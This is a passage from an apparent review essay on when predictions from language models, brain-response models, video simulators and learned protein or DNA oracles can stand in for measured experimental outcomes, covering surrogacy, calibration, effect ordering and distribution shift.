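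*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls this standard very high and probably unrealistic. That seems fair, since few treatments act through a single measurable route. For an average effect, Persson and colleagues require only that the version not change the average outcome at each score, so effects outside the score are harmless if they cancel out. But a researcher would need a reason to expect them to cancel out.

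A good correlation is much easier to obtain, and many people treat it as enough. Cancer researchers distinguish two questions, set out in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*. One is whether patients who do better on the surrogate also live longer. The other is whether a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on survival, which they answer by comparing many trials. Tumour response has failed as a surrogate for survival in most advanced solid tumours examined this way, while relapse-free survival has passed in several settings, including colon cancer treated after surgery. Measuring a model's held-out accuracy answers a version of the first question.

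*Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) shows that even knowing the surrogate causes the outcome is not enough. In another made-up audience for the charity's advert, the edit raises arousal by 2 points for half the viewers, and each point makes them give 1 unit less. For the other half, the edit doesn't change arousal, but each point would have made them give 3 units more. On average, the edit raises arousal by 1 point, and each point of arousal raises giving by 1 unit. But the edit's average effect on giving is (−2 + 0) / 2 = −1, because it raises arousal only in viewers who give less when aroused. This happens even though the edit affects giving only through arousal. If the charity knew which viewers were in which half, it could include that in C and the problem would go away.

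*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule out the paradox. Within each version, higher scores must go with better outcomes. The edit must push scores up across the whole range. Finally, at any given score, people who saw the edit must do at least as well as people who saw the original:

P(Y(1) > y | S(1) = s) ≥ P(Y(0) > y | S(0) = s).

These conditions are weaker than full surrogacy, but they ensure only that the sign of the effect is right. The charity's distressing footage violates the last condition, and nobody could discover that without recording donations from people who had seen the footage.

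### When the old relation stops holding

Ellenberg also worried that a surrogate may suit one class of treatments but fail for treatments that work differently, which is the comparability problem. If all the charity's past edits changed the music, its calibration describes how arousal caused by music relates to the outcome. Arousal caused by distressing footage may relate to it differently.

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models*, slightly reworded 30 moral scenarios from earlier research that language models and people had rated similarly. The similarity between their ratings fell significantly, by an amount that varied between models. A calibration learned on the original scenarios would therefore have been a poor guide to the reworded ones. Schröder and colleagues recommend checking the agreement between models and people for each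 specific experiment.

The relation can also change when the model changes. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?*, an article about the same research, points out that providers update and replace their models, so a calibration fitted today may be wrong in six months.

### The Upworthy headlines

Persson and colleagues tried their method on real experiments from Upworthy, a website that used to show visitors different headlines for the same article at random and count the clicks. An archive of 32,487 such tests from 2013 to 2015 is public. To study the effect of phrasing a headline as a question, the researchers found 417 usable tests that compared a question with a non-question. Real visitors' click rate was 0.116 percentage points lower for the questions.

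The proxy evaluator was gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model now far behind the best. Persson and colleagues asked it to predict each headline's click rate among Upworthy's readers of the time, repeated the request ten times and averaged the answers. They then calibrated these predictions with a straight-line regression, a random forest and gradient-boosted trees, always fitting the calibration on other tests. The last two methods can fit curves of almost any shape.

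| Estimate | Effect of a question (percentage points) | Share of the human effect | Gap from the human effect, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real visitors | −0.116 | 100% | |
| Raw predictions | −0.045 | 39% | 2.7 |
| Linear calibration | −0.056 | 48% | 2.3 |
| Random forest | −0.079 | 68% | 1.2 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | −0.072 | 62% | 1.4 |

The raw predictions got the direction of the effect right but only 39% of its size. With flexible calibration, the estimates are still about a third too small. Persson and colleagues say that flexible calibration closes the gap, but this is true only in the sense that the remaining gap could be due to chance. The flexible estimates also have nearly twice the standard error of the linear calibration estimate, which makes a gap harder to distinguish from chance. The study therefore shows that calibration helped, but it is weaker evidence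 that flexible calibration recovers the full effect.

If the model had memorised the archive, it could have recalled the click rates instead of predicting them. To check, the researchers gave it the first four words of 300 headlines and asked for the rest. It never came close to reproducing a headline.

### The falsification test

Surrogacy has a consequence that researchers can test wherever they have measured outcomes. If the version adds no information once the score is known, a calibration that is right on average should also be right on average within each version:

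E[Y − μ(C, S) | T = t] = 0, for t = 0 and t = 1.

To run the test, a researcher fits μ on some of the human data, applies it to the rest, and divides the average error by its standard error. A result far from zero means that surrogacy is false or that the regression has the wrong shape.

For Upworthy, Persson and colleagues fitted the calibration on the earliest 80% of the question tests and checked it on the latest 20%, pooling both kinds of headline. Linear calibration failed, missing by 3.8 standard errors. The random forest missed by 1.6 and the boosted trees by 1.4, so both passed. The 3.8 is the miss on the average level of clicks, though Spotify's article presents it as a miss on the treatment effect. Linear calibration missed the treatment effect by the 2.3 in the table. The two misses can differ because an error shared by both versions shifts the average level but cancels out when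 one version is subtracted from the other.

Failing the test is informative, but passing it proves little about a new edit, because data on old edits can't reveal a side route that only the new edit opens. Persson and colleagues simulated two old treatments that worked entirely through the score, learned the calibration from them, and applied it to a third treatment with a side route. The estimate for the third was 0.14 below the true effect of 0.72. The simulation is a slightly awkward illustration, since the estimate for the old treatments was also off, by 0.12 on a true effect of 0.30, but the argument doesn't depend on it.

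### The overlap bound

A regression is least reliable where it has no data, so Persson and colleagues also derive a limit on the damage when new scores fall outside the old range. For each version t, let TVₜ be the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of (C, S). It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. If the outcome never exceeds B in size, then

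|Δ_new − Δ_old| ≤ 2B(TV₀ + TV₁),

where each Δ is the calibrated effect computed on that set of data. The proof uses the fact that μ can't exceed B either, so moving a given share of the distribution can change its average only so much.

The bound holds but is very loose. Between the early and late Upworthy tests, the two distances were 0.83 and 0.82, which gives a limit of 3.30. Click rates lie between 0 and 1, so two effects on them can never differ by more than 2, and a limit of 3.30 rules out nothing. The actual discrepancy was at most 0.00013. Much of the shift came from a change in click rates over time that affected both kinds of headline alike, so it cancelled out when they were compared.

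The bound also uses the same μ throughout, so it covers new scores in unfamiliar ranges but not a change in what a given score means.

### Why averaging repeated draws helps

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same question can get a different answer each time. Write a single answer as S = θ + ε, where θ is the model's average answer and ε is random noise. Some high scores are then high only by luck, and the people behind them behave no differently from anyone else. A regression fitted to such scores learns that a high score means less than it does. In the linear case, the calibrated effect shrinks by the factor

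R = Var(θ | C) / (Var(θ | C) + σ² / K),

where σ² is the variance of the noise and K is the number of answers averaged. If the noise and the signal have equal variance, R is 0.5 with one answer and 0.91 with ten.

In a simulation with deliberately heavy noise and a true effect of 0.30, the average estimate was about 0.02 with one draw and 0.28 with 200 draws. Persson and colleagues suggest that 5 to 10 draws are often enough in practice. On the Upworthy data, most of the improvement came within the first few draws.

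They also use noise to explain why the raw predictions recovered only 39% of the effect. That doesn't follow from their result, which concerns calibrated estimates. Noise that averages zero makes a raw difference between two averages less precise, but doesn't shrink it. More likely, gpt-4o-mini systematically underestimated the effect of question headlines. Repeated draws can't correct a systematic error, and they make no difference with a brain-response model that returns the same number every time.

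### Errors in both directions

Most studies of language models have found simulated effects larger than the real ones, so users can't assume that simulated effects are always 39% of the real size and multiply by 2.6. In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, Cui, Li and Zhou (2024) had GPT-4 take the place of the participants in 154 published experiments. GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects, but only 19% of its confidence intervals contained the original effect size, and most of its effects were too large. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) reviews this work and adds that the models often produce significant effects where the original study found none.

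Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, compared GPT-4's predictions with 469 effects from 70 survey experiments in the United States. The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects but were systematically too big. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, says they were too big by a factor of about two. Halving them would be a sensible correction for surveys of that kind. Halving the Upworthy predictions would reduce the recovered share from 39% to about 19%.

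Even a single model can overestimate some effects and underestimate others. Li and Ji also used gpt-4o-mini in their study of climate messages. For the three messages they examined closely, it overestimated the effects on beliefs and policy support. For one of the three, which asked people to think about their future selves, it underestimated the effect on environmental action. Part of the problem is that the simulated answers link belief and action too closely. The correlation between them was between 0.39 and 0.75, depending on the prompt, compared with 0.11 among real participants.

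There is no general correction factor, so a user has to learn the factor through calibration, using experiments with the same model, outcome and kind of edit. Whether the effects are in the right order when their sizes are wrong depends on a separate condition called effect ordering.

### The case for substitution

The best argument for using the scores anyway is that they cost little to produce. An organisation with two hundred ideas and room for ten experiments has to discard most of the ideas somehow, and the alternative is usually somebody's hunch. Ashokkumar and colleagues found that GPT-4 predicted experimental results about as well as people's pooled forecasts did. The correlation stayed high for studies that were not yet public when the model's training data ended, so memorised results can't explain it. Spotify's article also recommends using model predictions to filter out weak ideas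 before running experiments.

The argument is even stronger for someone who has run many similar experiments. A publisher that has tested thousands of headlines has good reason to expect the old relation to hold for a new one. Medicine accepts some surrogates on this basis. Ellenberg noted that trials of new blood-pressure drugs only had to show that the drugs lowered blood pressure, because earlier trials had amply shown that lowering it prevents strokes and heart attacks.

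Persson and colleagues reply that the conditions are least certain to hold for new kinds of change, where a substitute for testing would be most valuable. Upworthy was close to an ideal case because the outcome was simple and the edits were all short texts of a kind very common in language models' training data. Most companies' experiments are far more varied, and there is no comparable evidence for changes to layouts, prices or algorithms. They argue that an experiment with people gives the right answer because of how it is designed, whereas one on a model depends on assuming that the conditions hold.

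Their reply is a good argument against replacing experiments with scores, but a weaker one against using scores for screening. People still test whatever passes the screen, so an inaccurate score mostly wastes an experiment. However, screening also discards edits that work by a route the score doesn't capture, as interferon did, and because those edits are never tested, nobody learns what they would have done.

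### Without measured outcomes

The invented health department has no past experiments, so it can't compute μ. Checking that the model predicts viewers' responses to ordinary videos may not make up for this. In a similar check, Li and Ji chose a prompt by how accurately it reproduced the answers of 5,093 people who had seen no climate message. That prompt made the estimates of the messages' effects less accurate in 8 of 9 combinations of model and outcome. In the worst case, Claude 3 Haiku's predictions about environmental action, the error rose from 8.4 points to 44.2.

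The department cannot settle the matter by analysing the scores further. In one audience, edit A might affect memory only through the brain response that the readout measures, while in another the new opening shot might also distract people from the advice. The videos, the model and the +0.12 would be identical in both cases, so no calculation on them can show which audience the department has. The scores alone also cannot establish comparability, because the department can check whether new scores fall in a familiar range but not whether a given score still goes with the same level of recall. To check either condition, it needs grounding data, meaning measured outcomes for edited inputs of the kind being scored.

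## When the ranking can be right although the effect sizes are wrong

Suppose every model contrast in the invented example were two-fifths of its correct size. The health department would badly underestimate how much its edits improve memory, but it would still rank them correctly, which is enough to decide which one to test first. Effect ordering means that a larger model contrast always goes with a larger real effect, even if the contrasts are the wrong size. This is a weaker requirement than correct effect sizes, but it still depends on conditions that accurate predictions for ordinary inputs don't guarantee.

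### Estimation, ordering and classification

A similar problem arises in marketing, where companies often choose whom to show an advert by predicting who is likely to buy, although that prediction doesn't estimate the advert's effect. In *The Amenability Framework*, Fernández-Loría and Loría (2025) ask when such predictions can still pick the right people.

Write β(x) for the average effect of the advert on people with characteristics x, and θ(x) for their score. A user can make three different claims for the score:

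- Effect estimation: θ(x) = β(x), so the score is the size of the effect.
- Effect ordering: θ(x) > θ(x′) exactly when β(x) > β(x′).
- Effect classification: θ(x) > c exactly when β(x) > t, so a cut-off c on the score separates effects above t from the rest.

Fernández-Loría and Loría define classification as identifying the top k customers, for a company that can afford to treat only that many, and prove that correct ordering gives correct classification for every k. The reverse doesn't hold, since the hundred customers with the highest scores can be the right hundred but in the wrong order.

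The health department has to estimate effects to find out how many more viewers will remember, but it only has to order the edits to find the best one. Deciding whether an edit beats the original is classification with t = 0. Ordering alone isn't enough for that, because although a cut-off on the score separates the edits that beat the original from those that don't, nobody knows where it is.

*Rank-Learner* (Arno, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) explains why effects are easier to rank than to estimate. Minimising the squared gap between a model's score and the true effect has only one best solution, the true effect itself. If training instead compares pairs of people and penalises the model only when the person with the smaller effect gets the higher score, any strictly increasing function of the effect does equally well. The advantage is smaller in practice because the method needs a smoothed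 version of the pairwise rule, and the best solution to that version is the true effect divided by a known number, plus an unknown constant. Every difference between two effects could be recovered from that solution, so the method leaves only the constant undetermined.

### When predictions put people in the right order

Fernández-Loría and Loría trace differences in effects to what they call amenability, a person's proclivity to be influenced by the intervention. For a handbag advert, this might be an interest in handbags, which also shows up in someone's browsing history. Ordering then rests on two conditions. The quantity S that the model predicts must depend on a person's characteristics X only through amenability A:

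E[S | A, X] = E[S | A].

This average must also rise steadily with A. Neither condition constrains magnitude, so a score can satisfy both even if it is in the wrong units and off by a large factor.

The second condition is the one most likely to fail for predictions of who will buy. Fernández-Loría, Hou and Loría (2026), in *When Do Experiments Improve Treatment Prioritization?*, replace amenability with an explicit model and reach a more guarded conclusion. They compare the problem to choosing whom to push into a swimming pool. Somebody standing at the edge needs only a tap, but may be about to jump in anyway. In their model, a person acts when an underlying index plus some random noise crosses a threshold, and the treatment raises everyone's index by the same amount δ. If F is the cumulative distribution of the noise and μ the person's index, the effect is

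β = F(μ + δ) − F(μ).

The treatment effect is largest at μ = −δ/2, for people slightly less likely than not to act on their own. With logistic noise and δ = 0.5, the treatment adds 5.5 percentage points for someone whose chance was 10%, 12.4 for someone at 44%, and only 1.9 for someone at 95%. The prediction completely determines the effect here, but a company that ranked people by it would start with those who gain least. Ranking can also fail because two people with the same prediction may respond differently to the treatment, and no rearrangement of the predictions can separate them.

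Fernández-Loría and colleagues reanalysed a randomised advertising experiment with about 14 million users, most of whom were very unlikely to visit the advertiser's site. Showing adverts to the 1% with the highest predicted chance of visiting would have brought 0.29 extra visits per 1,000 users. Choosing the 1% whose predicted chance was closest to 50% would have brought 0.61, and choosing by effects estimated from a million treated users would have brought about 1.7. For a campaign covering half of all users, ranking by predicted chance of visiting worked as well as any other method. That ranking was sound for almost everybody but wrong at the very top, which matters because people mostly use rankings to choose from the top.

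### From ranking people to ranking edits

This theory covers ranking people for one treatment. The health department has to rank five treatments for one audience, which requires further assumptions.

With a single advert, one relation connects the score to the effect for everybody, but five edits are five treatments, and each could have its own relation. New music might raise the predicted brain response and do little for memory, while a clearer opening shot might do the reverse. The department has to assume that the same increasing function links the model contrast to the real effect for all five edits. It also has to keep the original video, audience, readout and file processing the same for all of them.

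If the score is an average over many simulated viewers, it may rank edits wrongly even when each viewer's score increases with the real effect. Suppose a language model returned the square root of each viewer's real effect. Its scores would rank any two edits correctly for any one viewer. But if one edit has effects of 0 and 9 on two viewers, and another has an effect of 4 on both, the average effects are 4.5 and 4, while the average scores are 1.5 and 2. The edit with the smaller average effect gets the higher score. This can't happen if the relation is an increasing straight line, because the average score is then the same function of the average effect.

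### Scale, shared bias and edit-specific error

A straight line is also easier to work with. Write τᵢ for the real effect of edit i, and let

Δsᵢ = a·τᵢ + b + eᵢ.

Here a is the scale, b is a bias that every edit shares, and eᵢ is an error specific to edit i. Editing software that slightly sharpens every video it saves creates a shared bias if the model responds to sharpness.

Comparing two edits removes it:

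Δsᵢ − Δsⱼ = a(τᵢ − τⱼ) + (eᵢ − eⱼ).

Comparing an edit with the original does not cancel the shared offset b, because the original never went through the software and its contrast with itself is zero by definition. The predicted contrast is therefore still a·τᵢ + b + eᵢ. Even if the edit-specific error eᵢ is zero and a is positive, this contrast is above zero whenever the true effect τᵢ is greater than −b/a. If b is positive, a mildly harmful edit can therefore appear better than the original.

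Suppose b is 0.05 in the invented example. Without it, the contrasts of A to E would be +0.07, +0.05, −0.02, −0.04 and −0.12. The order stays the same, but C and D change from slightly better than the original to slightly worse.

The scale a must be positive, because a negative scale would reverse the ranking and a scale of zero would leave only error. It must also be the same for every edit. If a is 1 for music edits and 0.2 for wording edits, a music edit that helps 2 more viewers in a hundred gets a contrast of 2, while a wording edit that helps 5 more gets a contrast of 1. The model then ranks the less useful edit first, even though it would rank the edits within each type perfectly. Edits of the same type are more likely to share a scale, so it is safer to compare edits within a type than across types.

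A correct ranking requires much less than surrogacy, as the made-up charity advert shows. Each extra point of predicted arousal brought in half a donation per thousand viewers, but the distressing footage lost 8 donations in a way the score didn't capture. If x is the rise in predicted arousal, then τ = 0.5x − 8, or x = 2τ + 16. If the charity makes several versions that all contain the same footage, surrogacy fails for each version, but the ranking is correct, with a = 2 and b = 16. If only some versions contain the footage, b is no longer the same for all of them, and the ranking favours the versions that put viewers off.

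Some errors in published comparisons look like errors of scale. GPT-4's predictions for American survey experiments were about twice the right size, and gpt-4o-mini's raw predictions for the Upworthy headlines were 39% of the right size. Neither error would change a ranking if it multiplied every effect by the same factor. But a single average effect can't show that it did. A prediction of −0.045 where the truth is −0.116 fits a scale of 0.39 with no bias just as well as a scale of 1 with a bias of 0.071.

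### The chance of ordering two edits correctly

In practice the edit-specific errors are never zero, so a ranking is right only with some probability. Take two edits whose real effects differ by d, and suppose their errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation s. The difference between the two errors then has variance s² + s² = 2s², so the difference in contrasts is normal with mean a·d and standard deviation √2·s. The better edit gets the higher score when this difference is above zero, which happens with probability

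Φ( a·d / (√2·s) ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal.

Suppose a is 0.4 and one edit helps 2 more viewers in a hundred than the other, so d is 2 and a·d is 0.8. If the error s is 2, the model has a Φ(0.28), or 61%, chance of ordering the pair correctly, which is little better than chance. If s is 0.5, the probability is Φ(1.13), or 87%. With the larger error, the real difference would have to be about 9 viewers in a hundred for the model to order 90% of such pairs correctly.

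These percentages describe many pairs of similar edits. A model that always returns the same number for the same input ranks any particular pair either correctly or incorrectly.

Only the ratio of a to s matters in the formula. Doubling every score doubles both and leaves the ranking unchanged, so a calibration that only rescales the scores can correct the sizes without improving the order. A score with the wrong scale can even rank better than one with the right scale. Fernández-Loría and colleagues give the example of two people with a 20% and a 10% chance of acting without treatment, whose treatment effects differ by 3.7 percentage points. If every estimate has an error of 3 points, ranking the pair by estimated effects is right 81% of the time. Ranking them by their predicted chances of acting without treatment, which differ by 10 points, is right 99% of the time. The predicted chances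 are badly biased as estimates of the effects, but they rank the pair better because the bias widens the gap between the two people without increasing the error.

Errors are often not independent. Two edits that both speed up the video probably cause similar prediction errors, and any error they share cancels, as b does. If the two errors have a correlation of r, √(2(1 − r))·s replaces √2·s in the formula. With s = 2 and r = 0.75, the chance of a correct order rises from 61% to 71%. Similar edits are therefore easier to rank for a given real difference, but the real differences between them are usually smaller.

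### Accuracy across videos and accuracy across edits

The standard deviation s describes errors in comparing edits of the same input, and a held-out correlation reveals very little about it. To see why, imagine a large collection of videos, each in several versions. The numbers are again made up. Let the score and the outcome of each version be

score = u + v, outcome = u + w,

where u belongs to the video and is the same for all its versions, while v and w vary from version to version. Some videos are simply more memorable than others, so let u have a variance of 9. Let v and w each have a variance of 1 and be independent of u and of each other.

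Score and outcome then have a covariance of 9 and a variance of 10 each, so their correlation over the whole collection is 9/10 = 0.9. Two versions of one video share the same u, so their scores differ only in v and their outcomes only in w. These differences have a correlation of 0, so the evaluator is useless for choosing between edits, even though most people would call it excellent based on its overall correlation.

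The model could even be worse than useless at ranking versions. If v and w have a correlation of c, the overall correlation becomes (9 + c)/10. This is 1.0 when the model puts every set of versions in perfect order and 0.8 when it puts every set in reverse order, so the held-out correlation depends only slightly on how well the model orders the versions within a set, which is the one ability the user needs.

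Enformer, the gene-activity model, showed much the same pattern, predicting differences between genes well but differences between people for the same gene poorly. Rodrigues's memorability readouts have so far passed only the easier test, predicting differences between clips. Testing whether they can rank versions of the same video requires measured outcomes for several versions of it. The relevant correlation is between the versions' scores and outcomes, after subtracting each video's average score and average outcome.

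### Choosing a model by its realism

The climate-message study by Li and Ji suggests that accuracy on ordinary responses is a poor guide for choosing a model or prompt when such measurements are unavailable. The language models in the study matched two simple regressions on individual answers but made errors about twice as large on treatment effects, and the rank correlation between the two kinds of error was only 0.10.

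The factor of two is slightly unfair to the language models, because Li and Ji fitted the regressions separately for each message, using people who had already seen it, and nobody has such data for a new edit. The correlation of 0.10 may also be somewhat too low. With 59,508 people divided among 62 countries and 12 experimental groups, each measured effect compares groups of about 80 people on average. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, the difference between two such groups has a standard error of about 4 points, and noise of that size weakens any correlation. Because the correlation is across countries, it shows only that the models did not reliably estimate effects better in countries where they imitated people better.

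The results on prompts are more worrying because the prompt that looked most realistic usually made the effect estimates worse. It gave the model six real answers from similar people. For simulated participants in a message group, those people had seen the same message. Another prompt, which had the model reason from a person's values to their beliefs and norms before answering, improved the effect estimates in 8 of 9 cases. It reduced the average error to between 5.4 and 5.8 points, close to that of the regressions. Selecting for realism would not reliably have found this prompt. Across prompts, models and outcomes, larger gains in realism tended to go with larger increases in effect error (ρ = −0.52, with a wide 95% interval from −0.79 to −0.07).

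The choice of prompt accounted for less than 1% of the variation in response error, but the prompt and its interaction with the type of outcome accounted for 21% to 65% of the variation in effect error, depending on the model. A researcher who looked only at response error would have concluded that the prompt hardly mattered.

The three models were small and are now old, and Li and Ji did not train them further. Better models may well have smaller errors of both kinds. But the reason for testing the two separately applies to any model, because subtraction cancels only the errors that both groups share.

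Li and Ji still recommend using the direction and order of simulated effects to choose which studies to run on people. Their error measure is the absolute gap between predicted and measured effects, which doesn't show whether the direction or order is right. A model that overestimated the effects of all 11 messages by 9 points would have a large error but rank them perfectly. GPT-4o-mini's errors are some evidence against such a uniform bias, since it overestimated one message's effect on beliefs but underestimated its effect on action. A ranking by predicted action could therefore differ from a ranking by predicted belief because of the model's errors rather than how people respond.

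*DreamTrue* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares a video model for simulating robots before and after a final stage of training. On recorded movements, the two versions had nearly the same overall quality score, 72.84 before and 72.51 after. On 160 altered movements, human judges found physically implausible interactions in 48% of the earlier version's videos and 6% of the later version's. Someone choosing between the versions by the quality score would have picked the worse simulator. The recordings mostly showed successful attempts, and a model trained on them may generate an object rising with the gripper even after the gripper has missed it.

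### Errors of scale and bias in robot simulators

Researchers can check a robot simulator by plotting each policy's simulated success rate against a reference. *PrimeSim* (Davies, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of r = 0.99 between success rates in its video model and in LIBERO, a conventional physics simulator. The points must therefore lie very close to a straight line, but the correlation doesn't give the line's slope or intercept. A simulator that always reported 70% of the true rate would have a correlation of exactly 1 and rank every policy correctly, but its errors would grow with performance. It would report 7% for a policy that succeeds 10% of the time, an error of 3 points, and 63% for one that succeeds 90% of the time, an error of 27 points.

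Such a simulator compresses the gaps between policies, so a smaller edit-specific error is enough to swap two of them. Two strong policies that really score 90% and 85%, for example, would be only 3.5 points apart in the simulator. On a benchmark of simulator behaviour, PrimeSim scored best of six models on four of the five parts, but on reproducing the results of small and large changes to a movement, it scored 70.2 against 77.0 for the best model. Davies and colleagues conclude that its fine-grained control is not yet the best available. A high correlation across policies of very different quality doesn't show that a simulator can correctly rank two that are nearly equal.

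The comparison in *DreamTrue* shows the opposite error, in which weak policies look too good. Li and colleagues ran four policies on three two-armed tasks in a physics simulator, with both familiar and randomised surface textures, for ten episodes per combination. They then fed the recorded movements to DreamTrue and an older video model, Ctrl-World, and asked people to judge from the generated videos whether the robot had succeeded.

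| Video model | Fitted line (x is the true success rate) | Failures shown as successes | Successes shown as failures | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ctrl-World | 0.919x + 0.087 | 26 of 144 | 13 of 96 | 0.850 |
| DreamTrue | 1.032x − 0.009 | 12 of 144 | 11 of 96 | 0.937 |

The line fitted to Ctrl-World's scores gives a success rate of about 9% to a policy that never succeeds and about 100% to one that always succeeds. This inflation of weak policies' scores is misleading for anyone deciding whether a robot is good enough to use. But the lower rank correlation comes from the scatter around the line, because a line with a positive slope keeps the policies in the same order. Correcting Ctrl-World's scores with the fitted line would make the success rates more accurate on average and leave the rank correlation at 0.850.

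A simple calculation shows when inflation of this kind is harmless. Suppose a simulator turns each failure into an apparent success with probability f and always shows real successes correctly. A policy with true success rate p then gets

p + f(1 − p) = f + (1 − f)p,

which is a scale of 1 − f and a shared bias of f. Weak policies gain most because they have more failures to convert, and the order survives as long as f is the same for all of them. It may not be. A policy that often nearly grasps the object probably produces more false successes than one that misses by a wide margin. If f is 0.4 for a policy with a true rate of 30% and 0.1 for a policy with a true rate of 40%, their simulated rates are 58% and 46%, and the worse policy wins.

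DreamTrue's correlation of 0.937 is good, but it covers 24 combinations of task, policy and texture, so some of the agreement may come from predicting which tasks are hard, just as a memorability score can predict which videos are memorable. Someone choosing a policy for one task would compare four success rates, each based on ten episodes, and the correlation doesn't show how often the best of the four ranks first. The reference was a physics simulator, so the correlation also can't reveal errors that the simulator shares with the video model.

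## Checking whether edited inputs fall outside the training data

A model used as a proxy evaluator is most likely to misjudge edited inputs that fall outside its training data. Users can't compute the error without new measurements, but they can check beforehand how unusual each edited input is compared with that data.

A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model learned from and those it has to score, or in how inputs relate to outcomes. The distribution behind the training data splits into two factors,

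p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x),

and either can change. In a covariate shift, p(x) changes, so the model receives inputs that were rare or absent in training. In a concept shift, p(y | x) changes, so the same input now leads to a different outcome. Checks on the inputs alone can reveal a covariate shift but never a concept shift.

### Four ways an edit can leave the model's range

Editing tools leave traces that software can usually detect from the inputs alone, even when viewers miss them. To replace one part of a picture, many image generators compress the whole picture into a short code and redraw all of it. Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, found that this redrawing accounted for 97% of the change in fine detail outside the edited area. The code leaves out most of a camera's random speckle, so the new picture is slightly too smooth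 everywhere. *Order within Chaos* (2026) reports that generated regions also vary too little in their fine detail and that a seam forms where they meet the original.

An edit can also combine familiar features in an unfamiliar way. In a standard test with photographs of faces, most of the blond people in the training data are women, and the test photographs show blond men. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *ODP-Bench* that models tend to classify these men as not blond, with high confidence. Blond hair and male faces are both common in the training data, so a check that looks at one feature at a time finds nothing unusual. The unusual combination can be detected from the inputs, but only by a check that represents both features together.

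Some edited files are in a format the model wasn't built for. *CURE-OOD* (2026) covers models that predict patients' survival from medical scans. When the scanner settings differed from those in training, the models tended to predict a higher risk, so someone comparing two groups of patients could mistake a difference in settings for a real difference in risk. The tool that scored a still advert as a 7.5-second video risked a similar error. Format changes are the easiest to detect, because a user can read the length, resolution and frame rate from the file.

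Finally, the relation between input and outcome may have changed since the training data was collected. Suppose an editor adds a clip of a film star who appears in many of the training videos but has since been disgraced. The clip resembles the training data, and no analysis of its pixels can show that viewers now respond to it differently.

Automatic detectors are much better at flagging an unusual input than at identifying how it is unusual. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) tested several detectors on images that were unusual in different ways. The detectors separated these images well from ordinary ones, but gave heavily overlapping scores to the different kinds of unusual image. The user therefore has to work out how an edited input is unusual from what the edit changed.

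### Why a small visible edit can be a large move

A model receives a picture as a long list of numbers, and many tiny changes to them can add up. If the model's score is a weighted sum, s(x) = Σ wᵢxᵢ, and every number moves up or down by ε at random, most of the effects cancel and the score typically moves by about ε√(Σwᵢ²). If every number instead moves in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by εΣ|wᵢ|, which is √n times as much when all n weights are the same size. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels contains 786,432 numbers, so the score moves nearly 900 times as far, although both changes look equally faint. Many real models behave roughly like weighted sums over small changes. Editing software processes the whole file in the same way, so its changes are not random, and they can add up if the model responds to them.

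*Do Underwater Image Quality Metrics Agree with Human Perception?* (Singh, Rajput and Vishwakarma, 2026) measured how sensitive image-quality metrics are to such changes. Halving the size of two versions of the same photo reversed the median metric's ranking of them in 27% of pairs. Mirroring both versions, which can't affect their quality, reversed it in 7%. In every scene, changes of at most 2 brightness levels out of 255, chosen to exploit a metric, made all five metrics tested this way rank the raw photo above the version people liked best.

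The opposite also happens, as with the moved logo that TRIBE v2 may barely register.

### *Overconfident Oracles*

Researchers who design proteins and DNA often score their designs with a learned predictor, which they call an oracle. *Overconfident Oracles* (Surana, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such predictors rank design methods consistently. It compared 12 well-known methods on two tasks: designing 50-letter stretches of DNA that would lead cells to make more of a protein, and designing brighter variants of green fluorescent protein, a chain of 237 amino acids. Each method ran eight times and produced 128 sequences per run. The paper ranked the methods by the highest score in each run, averaged over the eight runs.

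They then retrained the same predictor five times for each task, changing only the random seed. On the protein task, the top method was MINs in three retrainings, BootGen in one and CbAS in one. On the DNA task, CMA-ES came second in one retraining and eighth in another.

Some of the ranking stayed stable. On the DNA task, BootGen came first in all five retrainings, and REINFORCE and GFN-AL were always the last two. On the protein task, BootGen was always first or second, and the same four methods were always the bottom four. Retraining mostly reshuffled the methods near the top and in the middle, which makes it harder to choose the best one.

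Changing the architecture had a larger effect. Surana and colleagues compared three protein predictors: a transformer from the Design Bench benchmark, TAPE, and a model built on ESM-1b, a protein language model.

| Design method | Rank by Design Bench transformer | Rank by TAPE | Rank by ESM-1b |
|---|---|---|---|
| BootGen | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| REINFORCE | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| MINs | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| GFN-AL | 10 | 10 | 1 |
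| CMA-ES | 11 | 11 | 12 |
| BO-qEI | 12 | 12 | 2 |

BO-qEI ranked second under ESM-1b and last under the transformer and TAPE. Across all 12 methods, the rank correlation between the transformer and TAPE is 0.94, but between the transformer and ESM-1b it is only 0.13. A difference in training data is not enough to explain this, because TAPE and ESM-1b were trained on the same kind of sequences, with up to three mutations, and their rank correlation is only 0.22.

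The predictors were also inaccurate when Surana and colleagues checked them against measured brightness. TAPE did reasonably well on its training sequences but poorly on sequences with 4 to 15 mutations. The other two made large errors even on their training data. One possible reason is that about 40% of the measured proteins are dim and nearly all the rest are bright, so a predictor can reduce its average error just by predicting whether a sequence is bright or dim. That wouldn't help much in choosing the brightest of several bright designs.

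The DNA predictor gave scores of 0.78 and 0.86 to sequences that repeated a single letter 50 times, although the highest score in its data was 0.73. To see how errors vary across a whole set of possible sequences, the researchers used a smaller problem in which a laboratory had measured all 65,536 DNA sequences of eight letters. They trained a similar predictor on 1% of them. Its errors were larger on the other 99%, especially for the worst sequences and the best, which are the ones a designer is looking for.

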